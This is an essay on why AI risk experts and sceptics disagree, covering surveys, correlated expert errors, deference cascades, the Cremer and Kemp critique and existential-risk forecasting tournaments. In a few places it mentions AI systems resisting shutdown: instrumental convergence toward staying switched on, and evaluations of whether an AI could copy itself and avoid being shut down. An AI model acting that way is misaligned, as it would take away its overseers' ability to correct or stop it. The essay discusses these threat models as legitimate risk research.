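AI risk specialists may be more worried than other researchers because worried people choose the field, or because studying the subject makes people worry. Theologians are more likely than other people to believe in God, probably because believers choose theology. If the specialists' worry has a similar origin, their high estimates mostly reflect who chose the field. But lung doctors worry more about smoking than other people do, partly because of what they see at work. If the specialists have likewise become worried through their work, other researchers should move their own estimates some way towards the specialists'.

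Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied how much AI experts know about AI safety. Of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, 111 (about 10%) replied. About 9% of respondents, or ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. The published averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs.

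Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents knew the fewest safety terms. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

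Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried read about AI safety and picked up the terms, or if people got both the worry and the vocabulary from their friends. "Coherent extrapolated volition", another of the four terms, is Yudkowsky's own phrase, so recognising it shows contact with his circle at least as much as an understanding of AI.

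The correlations are also weak. Knowing instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with believing that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers don't seem to explain most of the pattern. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%, still far below 41%, though that 21% would be only four people.

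Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest. A sceptic's conclusion from this that worry comes from not understanding the systems would have the same weakness as Field's conclusion. The two camps also overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

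One part of the study could have separated the effect of learning about AI risk from the effect of who chooses to learn about it. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment, a dramatic scenario by Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

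AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that selection explains more of the gap in concern between summit guests and typical researchers than knowledge does. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject were at most somewhat more worried than the others. If study alone could make a typical researcher as worried as a typical summit guest, that difference should have been much larger.

### How much a thousand opinions weigh

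A large number of experts is good evidence only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and their estimates are all equally reliable. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, a measure of its typical size, the variance of the error in the group's average is:

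σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For *m* people with unrelated errors it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| People in the group | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.3, 100 estimates are about as informative as 3.3 independent ones, and 1,000 are hardly more informative. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent estimates, where ρ is the correlation. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring the real correlation would require knowing how far each estimate was from the truth, and nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. But even a correlation of 0.01 would make 100 estimates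 only about as informative as 50 independent ones.

The same formula applies to sceptics. Many senior AI researchers lived through the same cycles of inflated promises, and may all have learned to expect too little from the technology. If so, the "large, quiet majority" that Manning described may also count as only a handful of independent opinions.

Adding people from a different group helps much more than adding more people from the same group. Two groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, are worth 6.5 independent opinions, about twice as many as one group of 1,000. Four people with unrelated errors would count for more than one of those groups of 100. Hinton's change of mind may therefore be better evidence than the agreement of another hundred graduates of the same fellowship, because he built his career outside the field of AI safety. He and Bengio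 have known each other's work for decades, though, so they count as fewer than two independent opinions.

### Cascades and deference

Errors can also become correlated because people copy one another, even when everyone behaves sensibly. Economists call one form of this an information cascade. Suppose AI is either dangerous or safe, with both equally likely at the start. Each researcher studies the question privately and has a 70% chance of getting the right answer. The researchers then announce their conclusions one at a time, without giving reasons.

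The first two researchers say "dangerous". The third has found evidence that AI is safe, but with two findings against one, danger is still more likely, by 70% to 30%, so she also says "dangerous". The fourth learns nothing from her answer, because she would have given it whatever she had found. He is therefore in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, and they all say "dangerous" too. There is a 9% chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case a thousand people could end up agreeing on a mistake. If each had announced only their own finding, the majority would almost certainly have been right. If the first two had said "safe", everyone after them would have said "safe" as well.

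A cascade continues if people defer, adopting a view because someone they trust holds it, without judging the reasons themselves. It can stop if people explain their reasons and others check them. Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but a listener who mistakes it for independent judgement will count the same opinion twice.

Members of the AI safety community have written about this problem. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) assumed that most people don't have time to form their own view of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke asked them to say whom they were relying on instead of just giving a date, and thought that people might need to do the same when estimating the probability of doom. A commenter replied that listeners often think a technical argument has convinced them when they are deferring to the person who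 made it, and Clarke admitted to having done this a lot.

Clarke also helped to run a survey in October 2022 that asked 91 users of two internet forums whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were the respondents' own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written a long report on the subject. Each was at least twice as common as any of the remaining answers. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came next. The organisers thought the views of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky were similar enough to count as one cluster.

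This is good evidence that a few people strongly influenced forecasts in the community, but it does not show how strongly. The respondents were volunteers, and they were asked about dates rather than danger. The survey may also understate deference. Some people probably said they relied on their own judgement because it sounds better, and some of the people named less often may themselves have deferred to Cotra. One reader said that even the views they considered independent had been influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

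One critic raised similar doubts about the summit survey. He complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed, had given them memos by central figures, and had then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that some memos might have influenced the answers, but said that many attendees had probably answered before reading them and that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent.

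Some people try to limit the effect of deference. On the forum page of *Broad Timelines*, one writer says they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". They add that their independent views are hard to separate from deference, because their views come from talking to many people.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside the field

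In 2021 two researchers at the field's best-known institutes published a more general criticism. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call it vital to study global catastrophes, but argue that one unrepresentative set of values dominates the way researchers do it. They call this the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it has three parts:

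- transhumanism
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being and counts possible future people equally with those alive now
- strong longtermism, which in some situations makes the effects on the far future the deciding consideration.

Cremer and Kemp present evidence that few people hold these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians must be a small part of that group. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp also mention the field's dependence on a few billionaires, and call it "elitist" because a random choice from the population would be unlikely to produce the same decision-makers. In the book version (2024), they add that the approach fits the interests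 of elites who are adding to the danger.

Their best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find strange. A researcher who uses this definition might also recommend risky technologies that someone who only wanted to prevent extinction would reject.

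One can reply that people can fear extinction without holding these values. Cremer and Kemp accept that other moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, such as obligations between generations, although they don't think these reasons support strong longtermism. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special weight for the far future, would justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Consulting the public might not remove the concern either, since most American voters in YouGov's 2023 poll wanted the risk treated as a global priority.

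Another reply is that values and probabilities are separate. A utilitarian and someone who cares only about their own grandchildren can look at the same evidence and both estimate a 5% chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp similarly concede that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the philosophy's assumptions are right or wrong. Their criticism is stronger on which risks the field chooses to study, how it defines them and what it recommends. A small group with unusual values may also overlook solutions that would be obvious to other people.

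### Four months of argument

If experts and outsiders disagree because they know different things, they should move closer when they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

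The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where experts in the subject put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't.

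The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk. A reader also pointed out that four of the seven earlier estimates in the organisers' background material on AI were exactly 5%, which may have pulled the answers towards that number.

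Participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They mostly exchanged written comments with people they knew only by username, and replies could take more than a week. Some thought other participants' notes were hasty, and one suspected that belonging to a team had made people stubborn.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 avoided some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video about whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

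| Median estimate | Before | After | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% was not entirely due to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

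This is evidence against the idea that sceptics simply don't know the case for concern. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics had worked on the project for longer than the concerned experts. But the institute had recruited people who strongly disagreed, and people chosen for firm views may be unusually hard to persuade. It also found the concerned experts through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruist community.

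The groups differed less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would have displaced humans as the main force that decides what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement was about speed and whether people would have time to respond.

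Both groups also seem to have relied on their peers. One of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds by 2030 was whether others in their group did. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this more likely reflected trust in those people's reasoning than social pressure. Either way, it is evidence that sceptics' errors are correlated too.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the stalemate in the 2022 tournament. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, because nobody will be able to embarrass them by proving them wrong. They found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not especially extreme short-run ones. This group also overestimated other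 participants' forecasts of AI risk, as one might expect of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on these questions. Neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

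On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The next table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
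| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, so their ties to effective altruism don't seem to have made them exaggerate the pace of AI. This supports them on part of the disagreement, since the sceptics in the follow-up expected AI to take centuries longer to overtake people. But the four questions measured AI's abilities rather than its danger, and the results aren't fully independent, because one wave of progress in language models probably explains all four.

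The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast, so some individual errors must have cancelled out. But pooling the forecasts could not remove an error that almost everyone shared, such as expecting too little from AI.

Neither side's accuracy so far settles the argument about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

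### The origin of a belief and its truth

If people had come to fear AI through a process that would have convinced them whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear would not be evidence of danger or of safety. Similarly, if a faulty smoke alarm goes off every evening at six, its noise is no evidence of a fire, but one evening the kitchen may still be burning. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a belief as false because of where it came from.

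Concentration therefore weakens one argument, that AI is probably dangerous because many experts think so. The clearest example is the summit, whose 59 respondents came from a narrow range of organisations, often read the same people and had chosen to work on the risk. Their median of 25% may be only as informative as a few independent opinions. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence, because most of its respondents had no stake in the field. But many had hardly thought about the question, and they may share the habits of their profession. For the same reasons, the number of experts who dismiss the danger is weak evidence that AI is safe.

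Whether the direct arguments for concern are sound doesn't depend on how many people accept them. Good's argument about self-improving machines and Wiener's about badly chosen purposes may be wrong, but finding the mistake requires examining the reasoning, and the size of Moskovitz's donations is irrelevant to that. LeCun's argument about the limits of language models should also be judged on its reasoning, whatever his former employer had to gain from it.

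Concentration is still a problem for people who can't judge the arguments themselves and have to trust that someone has looked hard for mistakes. A community that recruits people who already agree may not look hard enough. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations would change their estimates. It mattered a lot to both groups whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. METR belongs to the field, but sceptics could repeat its tests instead of trusting its results.
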